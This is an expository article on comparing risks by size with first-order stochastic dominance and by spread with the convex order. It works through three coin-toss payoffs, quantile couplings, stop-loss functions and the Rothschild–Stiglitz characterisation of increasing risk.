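# Comparing risks by size and by spread with first-order stochastic dominance and the convex order

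## What it means to compare two risks

In decision theory and probability, a risk is an uncertain amount of money, or of some other quantity, together with the probabilities of the values it can take. Two risks can differ in size, meaning how large the amounts tend to be, and in spread, meaning how widely they vary around their average. First-order stochastic dominance is the standard way to compare risks by size, and the convex order is the standard way to compare the spread of risks with the same average. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, call the greater risk "larger" under first-order dominance and more "spread-out" under the convex order. Economists apply both comparisons to choices between investments, and actuaries apply them to insurance losses.

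### Three payoffs

A payoff is an amount of which more is better. Suppose that the toss of a fair coin settles each of these three payoffs:

| Payoff | Amounts, each with probability one half | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 or 60 | 50 | 100 |
| B | 20 or 80 | 50 | 900 |
| C | 50 or 70 | 60 | 100 |

The mean, or expected value, E[X], is the average of the possible amounts, weighted by their probabilities. The variance is the expected squared distance from the mean. Both outcomes of A lie 10 away from 50, so its variance is 10² = 100; the outcomes of B lie 30 away, which gives 900. A and B have the same size but different spread, while C is A with 10 added to each outcome, so it differs from A only in size.

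The distribution function F(x) = P(X ≤ x) gives the probability that the amount is at most x. It describes a risk completely, unlike the mean or the variance. For payoff A, F(x) is 0 below 40, one half from 40 up to 60, and 1 from 60 onward. The distribution function of C is the same function shifted 10 to the right, and that of B jumps at 20 and 80. Some authors prefer the survival function 1 − F(x), the probability that the amount exceeds x. Vincent (2026) uses it throughout *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* because studying large losses mostly means studying the chance of exceeding high thresholds.

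First-order dominance and the convex order compare only the distribution functions of two risks. Both comparisons give the same result whether one coin determines both A and C or each has its own coin. A payoff that is 40 or 60 with equal chances counts as the same risk as A even if it depends on the weather rather than a coin.

### Expected utility and Jensen's inequality

To get from distributions to choices, one needs a model of the person choosing. Machina (2008), in *Expected Utility Hypothesis*, calls expected utility the predominant model of choice under risk in economics, while noting a growing body of evidence that people systematically depart from it. In this model a person has a utility function u, which attaches a number to every amount, and chooses the risk with the highest expected utility E[u(X)]. A person who prefers more to less has an increasing u. ("Increasing" here allows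 flat stretches, as it does in most of this literature.)

The shape of u settles the person's attitude to risk. A function is concave when the straight line between any two points of its graph lies on or below the graph, and convex when that line lies on or above it. In symbols, φ is convex when

φ(pa + (1 − p)b) ≤ pφ(a) + (1 − p)φ(b)

for all amounts a and b and every probability p. The square root is concave: each extra unit adds less than the one before. The functions x² and |x − 50| are convex, although neither is increasing everywhere. A straight line is both concave and convex. Within expected utility theory, a risk-averse person is someone with a concave utility function over payoffs.

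The utility function √x is one of those that the eighteenth-century mathematicians Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli had in mind when they first proposed that people maximise expected utility. A person with this function gets utility √20 ≈ 4.47 or √80 ≈ 8.94 from payoff B, an average of 6.71. A certain payment of 50, the mean of B, has utility √50 ≈ 7.07, so this person prefers the 50. A certain payment of 45 has utility 6.71. Economists call this amount the certainty equivalent of B, and the person would give up 5 of the mean to avoid the uncertainty. For payoff A the certainty equivalent is about 49.5, so the person would give up only about 0.5.

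This is an instance of Jensen's inequality. For every convex function φ and every risk X with a finite mean,

φ(E[X]) ≤ E[φ(X)],

and for concave functions the inequality points the other way. The reason is short. Convexity guarantees that some straight line touches the graph of φ at the mean and lies nowhere above the graph. At every outcome, then, φ(X) is at least the height of the line. The average height of a straight line over all outcomes is its height at the mean, which is φ(E[X]).

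Jensen's inequality compares a risk with a fixed amount, its mean. It does not directly compare A and B, since both are uncertain. The convex order requires the same kind of inequality between two risks.

### One number, or agreement among many people

The simplest way to rank risks is to assign a number to each and compare the numbers. Any such index ranks every pair. C has the highest mean, and A and B tie. B has the highest variance, and A and C tie. Expected utility for one u is also an index. The person with utility √x ranks C first (its certainty equivalent is about 59.6), then A, then B.

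But another person may have a different u. Suppose one person owes 75 tomorrow and has no use for any smaller sum. Only B can pay that much, so this person chooses B over A and C. A second person needs 30 for rent and cares about nothing else. A and C are certain to cover the rent and B covers it half the time, so the second person avoids B. Both utility functions are increasing, though crude, yet the two people disagree about A and B. They could not disagree in this way about A and C, because C can pay 10 more than A whatever the coin shows, and nobody who prefers more to less would choose A over C.

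One can therefore keep only the comparisons on which a whole class of people agrees, which gives a partial order. This order is transitive (if X is below Y and Y is below Z, then X is below Z), every risk stands in the relation to itself, and two risks that are each below the other have the same distribution. It may leave many pairs unranked. Nobody can observe another person's utility function directly, and *Riskiness*, a teaching essay on the HET Website, explains that this makes the approach attractive. A comparison that holds for the whole class needs only the distributions and a modest assumption about tastes.

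Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, draw the same contrast for spread. Their order ranks two risks with equal means only when all risk-averse people agree on the ranking. When it leaves two such risks unranked, some risk-averse people prefer one and some prefer the other. Variance ranks the pair anyway, which is convenient, but the ranking doesn't show that risk-averse people disagree.

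### Orders from test functions

The idea of agreement has an exact form that covers both comparisons. Choose a class of functions, called test functions. Then X is below Y in the order which that class defines when

E[φ(X)] ≤ E[φ(Y)] for every φ in the class

for which both expectations exist. Mosler and Scarsini (1991), in *Some Theory of Stochastic Dominance*, name two basic orders of this kind for amounts on the real line. The class of all increasing functions gives first-order stochastic dominance, X ≤st Y. The class of all convex functions gives the convex order, X ≤cx Y.

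Under the more familiar definition of first-order dominance, X ≤st Y when, for every threshold t, Y is at least as likely as X to exceed t. The function that equals 0 up to t and 1 above it is increasing, and its expected value is P(X > t) under X and P(Y > t) under Y. So if every increasing function has at least as large an expected value under Y as under X, the threshold condition holds. The converse is also true, because sums of such step functions approximate every increasing function.

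The convex order can rank two risks with finite means only if those means are equal. As Vincent points out, both x and −x are convex, so if X ≤cx Y, the first function gives E[X] ≤ E[Y] and the second gives E[X] ≥ E[Y]. Because the means must be equal, the convex order compares risks by their spread. First-order dominance can rank risks with different means because it uses increasing functions, which include x but not −x.

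First-order dominance ranks A below C (A ≤st C), but the convex order cannot rank them because their means differ. The convex order ranks A below B (A ≤cx B). Two test functions illustrate this ranking but do not prove it. The expected value of x² is 2,600 for A and 3,400 for B, and the expected distance from 50 is 10 for A and 30 for B. First-order dominance cannot rank A and B, as the examples of the person with the debt and the person with the rent showed. Neither order ranks B and C. Second-order stochastic dominance does, because every risk-averse person who prefers more to less would choose C over B.

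Müller notes in *Stochastic Orders Generated by Integrals* that if one class of functions contains another, any ranking by the larger class is also a ranking by the smaller. Enlarging the class therefore makes each ranking more informative but leaves fewer pairs of risks that can be ranked. At one extreme, the class whose only member is φ(x) = x ranks risks by their means, so any two risks with finite means are comparable. At the other extreme, the class of all bounded functions contains −φ whenever it contains φ, so all the inequalities become equalities and only risks with the same distribution are comparable.

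Different classes of functions can also define the same order. Müller advises using a small class to check whether an order holds and a large class to draw consequences from it. For first-order dominance, it is enough to check the step functions. For the convex order on a bounded range, it is enough to check the straight lines and the functions max(x − w, 0), which are flat up to w and then rise at a constant rate.

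The clause "for which both expectations exist" can make the comparison fail to be transitive. Müller gives an example with the Cauchy distribution, a symmetric bell-shaped distribution with so much probability far from its centre that it has no mean. Suppose φ(x) = x is the only test function. A certain payment of 1 is then "below" a Cauchy risk, and the Cauchy risk is "below" a certain payment of 0, because the Cauchy risk has no expectation that could violate the condition. Transitivity would put 1 below 0. The problem disappears if all the expectations involved exist. This is always true for first-order dominance, since the expected value of a step function is a probability. It is not always true for the convex order, which therefore needs care with infinite-mean risks.

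### Payoffs and losses

A larger amount is better if it is a payoff and worse if it is a loss. Economists usually write about payoffs, as Rothschild and Stiglitz do. Machina does too, with utility as a function of wealth. Actuaries usually write about losses, as Vincent does in explaining stochastic dominance. Both groups use the symbols ≤st and ≤cx, so readers of both have to check whether the symbols compare payoffs or losses.

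If A, B and C are what remains of a property worth 100 after an accident, the corresponding losses are 60 or 40 for A, 80 or 20 for B, and 50 or 30 for C. C is larger than A as a payoff but smaller as a loss, so first-order dominance reverses. The convex order does not change, because the losses of A and B both still average 50 and B's are still more spread out.

For any pair of risks, replacing each amount x with 100 − x reverses first-order stochastic dominance but leaves the convex order unchanged. The replacement reflects the test functions left to right. The increasing functions used for first-order dominance become decreasing, but the convex functions used for the convex order stay convex, so the convex order has the same test functions for x as for 100 − x.

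The change of sign does affect how the orders translate into preferences. With payoffs, a person who prefers more to less wants the larger risk under ≤st, but a risk-averse person wants the smaller risk under ≤cx. If u is concave, −u is convex, so X ≤cx Y gives E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)]. With losses, the smaller risk is better in both cases, which is convenient for actuaries. Vincent describes risk aversion over losses as a convex utility function, which is easiest to think of as a disutility, the harm from a loss that the person wants to keep low. For a person with utility √x, the disutility of losing l out of 100 is −√(100 − l), which rises faster and faster as l grows.

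### Where the two ideas come from

The mathematics of the convex order is older than its use in economics. G. H. Hardy, J. E. Littlewood and George Pólya gave necessary and sufficient conditions for one integral to be at least as large as another for every convex function, in a 1928 article and again in their book *Inequalities* (1934). Brunk's *On an Inequality for Convex Functions* (1956) restates their theorem in a form that covers distribution functions. The conditions are equal total weight, equal means, and an inequality for each function max(x − w, 0), which Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya called an "angle".

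Machina cites Quirk and Saposnik's *Admissibility and Measurable Utility Functions* (1962) for the result that a person respects first-order dominance exactly when their utility function is increasing.

Several people, working independently, brought the comparison of spread into economics within about two years. Hadar and Russell (1969), in *Rules for ordering uncertain prospects*, and Giora Hanoch and Haim Levy, in an article of the same year on the efficiency of choices involving risk, arrived at closely related criteria. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970) considered four plausible definitions of when one risk is more variable than another: it equals the other plus noise, every risk-averse person likes it less, it has more weight in its tails, or it has a greater variance. They proved that the first three agree and that variance gives a different ranking. They acknowledged that the problem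 was not new but thought their result was. The HET Website traces the proof back to Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya. In his 1992 survey, *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility*, Levy finds forms of stochastic dominance in use as early as 1932 and dates its extensive development, in fields from finance to agriculture, to 1969–1970.

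## First-order stochastic dominance compares the size of risks

First-order stochastic dominance compares two risks one threshold at a time. X ≤st Y means that

P(X > t) ≤ P(Y > t) for every number t.

If F and G are the distribution functions of X and Y, the condition means that F(t) ≥ G(t) for every t, since F(t) = 1 − P(X > t) and likewise for G. The larger risk has the lower distribution function because less of its probability lies at or below any given t. As Shaked and Shanthikumar (2007) point out in *Stochastic Orders*, requiring the inequality at every t gives the same condition whether it uses the chance of exceeding t or the chance of reaching at least t.

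The distribution functions of the payoffs A (40 or 60), B (20 or 80) and C (50 or 70) take only the values 0, ½ and 1. Each range below includes its lower end but not its upper end.

| Amount | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 to 40 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| 40 to 50 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| 50 to 60 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| 60 to 70 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| 70 to 80 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| 80 and above | 1 | 1 | 1 |

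C's entry is never above A's, so A ≤st C. B's entry is above A's between 20 and 40 and below it between 60 and 80, so neither A nor B dominates the other.

### Four equivalent statements

The threshold condition has three other forms, the first of which uses quantiles. The quantile of X at level p, written F⁻¹(p), is the smallest amount x for which F(x) is at least p. For A, it is 40 at levels up to one half and 60 at higher levels. When X is a loss, the quantile is called Value-at-Risk in finance.

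These four statements are equivalent:

1. At every threshold, Y is at least as likely as X to exceed it.
2. F⁻¹(p) ≤ G⁻¹(p) for every p between 0 and 1.
3. Some coupling, meaning a single experiment that produces an amount X̂ with the distribution of X and an amount Ŷ with the distribution of Y, gives X̂ ≤ Ŷ whatever happens.
4. E[φ(X)] ≤ E[φ(Y)] for every increasing function φ for which both expectations exist.

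The proof shows that each statement implies the next and that the last implies the first.

If F is nowhere below G, then F⁻¹(p) ≤ G⁻¹(p) for every level p. Let y = G⁻¹(p), so that G(y) ≥ p. Then F(y) ≥ p as well. The threshold F⁻¹(p) is the smallest amount at which F is at least p, so F⁻¹(p) ≤ y.

Now suppose that the quantiles have this ranking. Draw one random number U uniformly between 0 and 1, and set X̂ = F⁻¹(U) and Ŷ = G⁻¹(U). Then X̂ ≤ Ŷ for every U. Since F⁻¹(U) is the first point at which F reaches the level U, it is at most x exactly when U ≤ F(x). This happens with probability F(x), so X̂ has distribution function F. By the same argument, Ŷ has distribution function G.

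In the construction for A and C, A pays 40 and C pays 50 when U is at most one half. When U is higher, A pays 60 and C pays 70. C therefore always pays 10 more than A.

Such a coupling implies statement 4. If φ is increasing, then φ(X̂) ≤ φ(Ŷ) for every U, and averaging over U preserves the inequality. Statement 4 in turn implies the threshold condition, because the step functions described earlier are increasing.

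We construct the coupling only to compare the risks, and the real risks may be related differently. If A and C depend on separate coins, then a quarter of the time A pays 60 while C pays only 50. So Y can turn out worse than X even when X ≤st Y. But someone who cares only about the probabilities of the amounts can treat Y as if it always did at least as well as X.

Sources disagree somewhat about who proved this first. *Modularity Classes and Boundary Effects in Multivariate Stochastic Dominance* (2018) credits Hadar and Russell's 1969 article with the first proof that the threshold condition is sufficient for statement 4, and suggests that quantile couplings may give the easiest proof. But Machina cites Quirk and Saposnik's 1962 paper for the corresponding result about utility, and Mosler and Scarsini trace the order itself to Lehmann's *Ordered Families of Distributions* (1955). Lehmann,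 a statistician, wanted to make precise the idea that large values of a parameter go together with large values of the random quantity it governs. The coupling theorem also applies to quantities other than money, and Mosler and Scarsini credit Kamae, Krengel and O'Brien (1977) with a version for general partially ordered spaces.

### Dominance places no restriction on variance

In the coupling, the difference Z = Ŷ − X̂ is never negative, and Y has the same distribution as X̂ + Z. Navarro and Zapata (2025), in *Stochastic dominance of sums of risks under dependence conditions*, state that X ≤st Y exactly when adding some non-negative amount to X gives the distribution of Y. The amount added may depend on X, and this dependence affects how the variance changes.

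A payoff that dominates A can have a lower, higher or equal variance. A pays 40 or 60 with equal chances, so its mean is 50 and its variance is 100. A certain payoff of 60 dominates A because A never pays more than 60. It adds 20 to A's low outcome and nothing to the high one, which reduces the variance to 0. A payoff of 40 or 100 with equal chances also dominates A. It adds nothing to the low outcome and 40 to the high one, which raises the mean to 70 and the variance to 30² = 900. C adds 10 to both outcomes, so it has the same variance as A.

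If Z had to be independent of X, adding it could not lower the variance, since the variances of independent amounts add. Requiring independence gives a stricter comparison, which Navarro and Zapata call the convolution order. C is above A in this order, but the certain 60 is not, because adding an independent amount to A can never remove the uncertainty in A.

### The difference in means is an area

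If X ≤st Y and both means are finite, then E[X] ≤ E[Y], because the function φ(x) = x is increasing. The difference E[Y] − E[X] can be calculated exactly.

Take any two numbers x and y with x ≤ y. The thresholds that y exceeds and x does not form an interval of length y − x. If instead y is the smaller number, count the length of the interval as negative. Now put X and Y in one experiment, in any way at all, and average this signed length over the outcomes. The average of Y − X is E[Y] − E[X]. Each threshold t contributes to it the chance that Y exceeds t minus the chance that X does. Hence, for any two risks with finite means,

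E[Y] − E[X] = ∫ (P(Y > t) − P(X > t)) dt = ∫ (F(t) − G(t)) dt,

where the integral runs over all t. This is the area between the two distribution functions, with a positive sign where F is higher and a negative sign where G is higher.

In the table, the gap between A and C is one half from 40 to 50 and again from 60 to 70. The total area is 5 + 5 = 10, which equals the difference between their means, 50 and 60. The gap between A and B is one half on two stretches of length 20, but in opposite directions, so the signed area is 10 − 10 = 0, and the means are equal.

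First-order dominance therefore cannot rank two risks that have the same finite mean but different distributions. Suppose X ≤st Y and E[X] = E[Y]. Then F − G is never negative and its integral is zero. Distribution functions are right-continuous, so if F were above G at some point, it would stay above G for a short interval to the right, and the integral would be positive. So F = G everywhere. Denuit, Lefevre and Shaked (1998), in *The s–convex orders among real random variables, with applications*, prove a more general theorem by integrating in this way.

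Shaked and Shanthikumar reach the same conclusion from the coupling. Ŷ − X̂ is never negative, so if its mean is zero, it is zero with probability one. More generally, they show that if X ≤st Y and E[h(X)] = E[h(Y)], both finite, for just one strictly increasing function h, then X and Y have the same distribution. So if someone with utility √x is indifferent between two risks with different distributions, neither risk dominates the other.

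First-order stochastic dominance therefore cannot rank A and B, because they have the same mean. Chen and Wang regard this as a practical weakness, since different investment portfolios commonly have the same mean. The argument requires the mean to be finite. If a risk has an infinite mean, adding 1 to it gives a risk that also has an infinite mean but dominates the original.

A paper by Denuit, Lefevre and Shaked gives an example in which equal means arise naturally. Two neighbouring shops sell similar goods at similar prices, and customers queue at each. If the waiting time at one shop dominates the waiting time at the other, customers will usually go where the wait is shorter, so the slower shop has to improve its queue. This competition can be expected to continue until the average waits are equal. If the distributions still differ, first-order dominance can no longer rank the shops,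 but customers who dislike the occasional very long wait still have a reason to choose between them.

The difference in means also gives a test for dominance. Under every coupling of X and Y, the expected distance between the two amounts, E|Ŷ − X̂|, is at least the difference in means. Shaked and Shanthikumar prove that, when E[X] ≤ E[Y], the smallest expected distance over all couplings equals that difference if and only if X ≤st Y. For A and C, the difference in means and the smallest expected distance are both 10. A and B have equal means, but their smallest expected distance is 20.

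### What preserves dominance

If X ≤st Y and g is an increasing function, then g(X) ≤st g(Y), because g(X̂) ≤ g(Ŷ) in every outcome of the coupling. Capping payments therefore preserves dominance, as does any tax under which earning more never leaves a person with less after tax. For example, if a contract limits every payment to 55, A becomes 40 or 55 and C becomes 50 or 55, so C still dominates A. A decreasing function reverses the order.

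Dominance is also preserved when independent risks are added. If X₁ ≤st Y₁ and X₂ ≤st Y₂, with X₁ independent of X₂ and Y₁ independent of Y₂, then X₁ + X₂ ≤st Y₁ + Y₂. We can couple the first pair with one uniform random number and the second pair with another, independent one. Then X₁ ≤ Y₁ and X₂ ≤ Y₂, so X₁ + X₂ ≤ Y₁ + Y₂, and the sums have the right distributions because the two random numbers are independent. For example, two independent plays of A pay a total of 80, 100 or 120 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, while two independent plays of C pay 100, 120 or 140 with the same probabilities.

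Without independence, dominance between separate amounts need not carry over to their sums. If one coin toss settles two copies of A, so that both pay 40 or both pay 60, their sum is 80 or 120. If instead the second copy pays 60 when the first pays 40, and 40 when the first pays 60, the sum is always 100. Each copy has the same distribution in both arrangements, so the separate amounts dominate each other, but neither sum dominates the other.

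An insurer's total claims for a year are a sum with a random number of terms. Shaked and Shanthikumar show that the result extends to such sums when the claims are non-negative and independent of one another and of their number. If both the number of claims and the size of each claim are larger in the first-order sense in the second of two years, so is the total. The proof couples the number of claims as well as their sizes, so that the second year has at least as many claims as the first, and each of the first year's claims is matched with one at least as large. Any extra claims can't reduce the total because they are non-negative.

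### One crossing is enough to destroy it

The inequality has to hold at every threshold, so a single failure rules out dominance, however unimportant it looks. For example, almost everyone would give up a certain 50 for a payoff that is 49 with probability 0.001 and 1,000,000 otherwise. But this payoff does not dominate the certain 50, because a person who needs 50 and has no use for more does better with the certain payment. *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport* (2026) points out more generally that a payoff with any chance of falling below a fixed benchmark cannot dominate that benchmark.

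Normal distributions show how restrictive first-order stochastic dominance can be. Shaked and Shanthikumar give the rule that one normal risk dominates another exactly when its mean is at least as high and the two variances are equal. If the variances differ, the distribution functions always cross, because the more variable risk is more likely to produce sufficiently extreme amounts in either direction. Suppose one normal payoff has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean 10 and standard deviation 2. Their distribution functions cross at −10. The second payoff is more likely than the first to fall below any given level under −10, so it does not dominate, even though each payoff has less than a 1 in 10²³ chance of falling below −10.

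In other cases the crossing is substantial. Belzunce (2010), in *An Introduction to the Theory of Stochastic Orders*, compares two lifetimes whose chances of lasting beyond time t are exp(−t³) and exp(−√t). The second lasts longer on average, with a mean of 2 against about 0.89, but the first is more likely to last beyond any time between 0 and 1. At time 0.5 the chances are 88% and 49%. A patient choosing between two treatments with these survival times would want to know that, and couldn't learn it from the means. Shaked and Shanthikumar cite a result of Brockett and Kahane that no finite number of inequalities between moments (the mean and the expected values of X², X³ and so on) implies first-order dominance.

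Density functions give an easy way to recognise many ordered pairs. If X has density f, Y has density g, and g − f changes sign only once, from negative to positive, then X ≤st Y. This is because G(t) − F(t) adds up g − f from the left, so it falls below zero and then rises back to zero without becoming positive. Exponential waiting times with different means pass this test. For a mean of m, the chance of waiting longer than t is exp(−t/m). A wait with mean 20 dominates a wait with mean 10, although its variance is 400 and the other's is 100.

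When two distribution functions cross, one option is to tolerate small violations of dominance. According to *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* (2024), Leshno and Levy introduced relaxed versions of first- and second-order dominance in 2002. *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport* uses a version in which the area where the distribution functions are in the wrong order can be at most γ times the area where they are in the right order, for some γ between 0 and 1. Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary dominance, and since these are the two areas in the formula for the means, setting γ = 1 only requires E[X] ≤ E[Y].

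C's distribution function is below B's between 20 and 50, with an area of 15 between them, and above it between 70 and 80, with an area of 5. C therefore dominates B in the relaxed sense once γ is at least one third. Everyone whose utility is at most three times as steep at its steepest as at its flattest will accept this ranking. This group excludes the person who owes 75, whose utility jumps at that amount and is flat elsewhere. How much steepness to allow is a judgement about people's tastes, which the ordinary definition does not require.

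Risks that a person already carries can also remove a crossing. Adding the same independent amount Z to X and to Y preserves dominance, by the rule for sums, and it can also create dominance. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) prove in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* that whenever X and Y have finite means and Y's is higher, some independent Z makes Y + Z dominate X + Z. The gap between the new distribution functions at any point is a weighted average of the old gaps, with weights that come from the density of Z. If Z is spread widely enough, the weights are nearly equal over the range that matters, so the average has the same sign as the total area between the old distribution functions. By the area formula, that area is positive because Y has the higher mean.

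This has to work at every point at once. Normal noise alone fails because its density falls so fast far from the centre that a gamble's worst outcome gets nearly all the weight. Pomatto and colleagues therefore mix normal noise with a small component that has heavier tails. In one example, a gamble has equal chances of winning $12 and losing $10. A background risk with a standard deviation of $3,525 is enough to make taking the gamble dominate refusing it, and they consider a risk of that size plausible for someone exposed to unemployment or house price changes.

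No such noise can rank A and B, because their signed area is zero and adding the same independent amount to both leaves it at zero.

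## The convex order compares spread around a shared mean

The convex order can rank the payoffs A (40 or 60) and B (20 or 80), which first-order dominance leaves unranked. For two risks X and Y with finite means, X ≤cx Y when

E[φ(X)] ≤ E[φ(Y)] for every convex function φ.

If a risk X has a finite mean, E[φ(X)] is either finite or +∞ for every convex function φ, because φ never falls below its tangent lines and these have finite expected values. Textbooks differ on whether the condition should cover functions with infinite expectations. Côté and Wang (2025), in *On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean*, show that the choice makes no difference when both means are finite, but does otherwise.

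The means must be equal because x and −x are both convex, as explained in the first section. Rothschild and Stiglitz, who state the condition for concave utility functions, considered admitting only increasing ones and decided against it. The restriction would make no difference for risks with equal means on a bounded range, because adding a steep enough straight line to a concave function makes it increasing and changes both expected values by the same amount. But it would exclude −x, so the condition would no longer force the means to be equal.

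### The stop-loss function

Nobody can check every convex function one by one, but a single family is enough. The stop-loss function of a risk X is

Ψ_X(w) = E[max(X − w, 0)],

the expected amount by which X exceeds the threshold w. The name comes from insurance. Suppose X is an insurer's losses for a year and a second company agrees to pay whatever part of them exceeds w. Then Ψ_X(w) is the average payment, or pure premium, as Guéant (2026), in *Convex Order Beyond Dimension One*, explains.

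In each outcome, max(X − w, 0) is the length of the stretch of thresholds above w that X exceeds. Averaging over outcomes gives

Ψ_X(w) = ∫ P(X > t) dt, with t running from w to infinity.

The slope of Ψ_X at w is therefore −P(X > w). It lies between −1 and 0 and rises as w grows, so Ψ_X is decreasing and convex. Ψ_X approaches 0 for large w and E[X] − w for very low w, where X almost always exceeds w. Su, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Theorems for Increasing Convex and Weak 3-Convex Orders*, recall that, conversely, every function with these properties is the stop-loss function of some risk, and that F(w) is 1 plus its slope just to the right of w. The stop-loss function thus describes a risk as completely as the distribution function does.

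The values for A, B and C, where C is either 50 or 70, are easy to compute. At w = 40, for example, A exceeds the threshold by 20 half the time, which gives 10, and B exceeds it by 40 half the time, which gives 20.

| Threshold w | Ψ for A | Ψ for B | Ψ for C | B minus A | C minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| 40 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 5 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
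| 60 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 70 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For risks with finite means, X ≤cx Y exactly when E[X] = E[Y] and Ψ_X(w) ≤ Ψ_Y(w) for every w. One direction is immediate, since max(x − w, 0) is convex. For the other, take a convex function made of straight pieces. Its slope rises by some positive amount c₁ at a point w₁, by c₂ at w₂, and so on, so

φ(x) = a + bx + c₁ max(x − w₁, 0) + c₂ max(x − w₂, 0) + …

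The term a + bx has the same expected value under X and Y because the means are equal. Each of the other terms has an expected value at least as large under Y as under X. Any other convex function is the limit of an increasing sequence of such functions, formed by taking the maximum of more and more of its tangent lines, and the inequality still holds in the limit.

B's stop-loss function minus A's is 0 up to w = 20. The difference rises steadily to 10 at w = 40, stays at 10 until w = 60, and falls back to 0 at w = 80. It is never negative and the means are equal, so A ≤cx B. The ranking therefore holds for every convex function, whereas the comparison in the first section covered only x² and |x − 50|.

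The gap between C and A is 10 at low thresholds, which is the difference in means, and it only falls from there. Su and colleagues state that X ≤st Y exactly when the gap between the stop-loss functions, Ψ_Y − Ψ_X, is decreasing. Under the convex order, the gap has to start at 0 on the far left because the means are equal, and it may rise and fall any number of times as long as it never goes below 0.

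Other families of test functions also characterize the convex order, including the distances |x − t|. Since |x − t| = 2 max(x − t, 0) − (x − t), the expected distance from t is 2Ψ_X(t) − E[X] + t. When the means are equal, the difference between two expected distances is twice the difference between the stop-loss values. For A and B at t = 50, the expected distances differ by 20 and the stop-loss values by 10. Leskelä and Vihola (2014), in *Conditional convex orders and measurable martingale couplings*, show that X ≤cx Y exactly when E|X − t| ≤ E|Y − t| for every t. No separate condition on the means is needed, because the inequality gives E[X] ≤ E[Y] as t → −∞ and E[X] ≥ E[Y] as t → ∞.

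The convex order can also be stated with quantiles. X ≤cx Y exactly when, for every u, the average of the lowest share u of outcomes is at least as high for X as for Y, with equality at u = 1, where this average is the mean. The lowest half of outcomes averages 40 for A and 20 for B, and the lowest three quarters average about 46.7 and 40. Economists make the same comparison for incomes with Lorenz curves, which plot the share of total income that goes to the poorest part of a population.

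### Three descriptions of a riskier payoff

Rothschild and Stiglitz proved, as the first section mentioned, that three descriptions of a riskier risk agree. None of them mentions stop-loss functions. In exact form, Y is riskier than X on each of these descriptions:

- **Noise.** Y has the same distribution as X + Z, where the conditional mean E[Z | X = x] is 0 for every value x.
- **Agreement.** Every risk-averse person likes X at least as much as Y.
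- **Spreads.** A sequence of mean-preserving spreads, or the limit of such sequences, turns the distribution of X into that of Y.

A pair of integral conditions links the three. Let F and G be the distribution functions of X and Y, and let

T(y) = ∫ (G(t) − F(t)) dt, with t running up to y.

The conditions are that T(y) is never negative and that it returns to 0 once y has passed every possible amount. They restate the stop-loss condition. The integral of F up to y is E[max(y − X, 0)], the expected amount by which X falls short of y, and this equals Ψ_X(y) + y − E[X] (Chateauneuf, Cohen and Meilijson, 2004, *Four notions of mean preserving increase in risk*). When the means are equal, T(y) = Ψ_Y(y) − Ψ_X(y), which for A and B is the gap in the table.

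The proof shows that noise implies agreement, agreement implies the integral conditions, the integral conditions imply spreads, and spreads imply noise.

Given X = x, the noise Z has mean 0, so Jensen's inequality gives E[u(x + Z) | X = x] ≤ u(x) for every concave u. Averaging over X gives E[u(Y)] ≤ E[u(X)].

To turn A into B, the noise must move 40 and 60 to 20 and 80 without changing the average from either starting point. From 40, a fair gamble gives 20 with probability 2/3 and 80 with probability 1/3, since 2/3 × 20 + 1/3 × 80 = 40. From 60, the probabilities are reversed. The total chance of 20 is then ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/3 = ½, which matches B. For someone with utility √x, the gamble lowers expected utility from 6.32 to 5.96 starting from 40, and from 7.75 to 7.45 starting from 60, so this person prefers A.

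The noise in this example must depend on the starting amount. To reach 20 or 80, the noise must be −20 or 40 when the starting amount is 40, and −40 or 20 when it is 60. These two sets have no value in common, so Z cannot be independent of the starting amount.

It is also not enough for the noise Z to be uncorrelated with X. Suppose X is 40, 50 or 60 with equal chances, and Z is 1, −2 or 1 respectively. Z has mean 0 and is uncorrelated with X, and adding it raises the variance slightly. But X + Z is 41, 48 or 61, so its worst outcome is better than that of X. A person who suffers badly below 41 and is otherwise nearly indifferent to risk prefers X + Z. Requiring Z to have mean 0 given each value of X rules out this example, because Z is 1 when X is 40.

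**From agreement to the integral conditions.** Suppose every risk-averse person likes X at least as much as Y. The utility functions x and −x are both concave, so X and Y have equal means. The function −max(y − x, 0) is also concave, so E[max(y − X, 0)] ≤ E[max(y − Y, 0)], which is T(y) ≥ 0.

**From the integral conditions to spreads.** A mean-preserving spread in its simplest form takes some probability from one amount and moves it to a lower and a higher amount, in proportions that keep the mean. Its effect on T has the shape of a tent: T rises from the lower amount to the middle one and falls back to its old value at the higher one. Any sequence of spreads therefore satisfies the integral conditions. The hard part is the converse, which Abe (2024), in *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk*, proves for risks with finitely many outcomes by a short procedure:

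1. Find the lowest amount at which the current distribution has less probability than the target. Call it i.
2. Find the lowest amount at which it has more than the target. Call it j.
3. Find the next amount above j at which it has less. Call it k.
4. Move probability from j to i and k, keeping the mean, until at least one of the three amounts has its target probability. Then start again.

The integral conditions imply that i lies below j, because if the first discrepancy were a surplus, T would initially go negative. Each round permanently settles at least one amount, so the procedure ends.

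It remains to check that T, now measured from the new distribution to the target, is non-negative. Below j the new distribution has no surplus, so its distribution function is not above the target's and T cannot fall. T is therefore non-negative at j. The move left T unchanged at k, so it is still non-negative there. Between j and k the new distribution has no deficit, so the slope of T never increases and T is concave. A concave function that is non-negative at both ends of an interval is non-negative throughout it, so T is non-negative between j and k.

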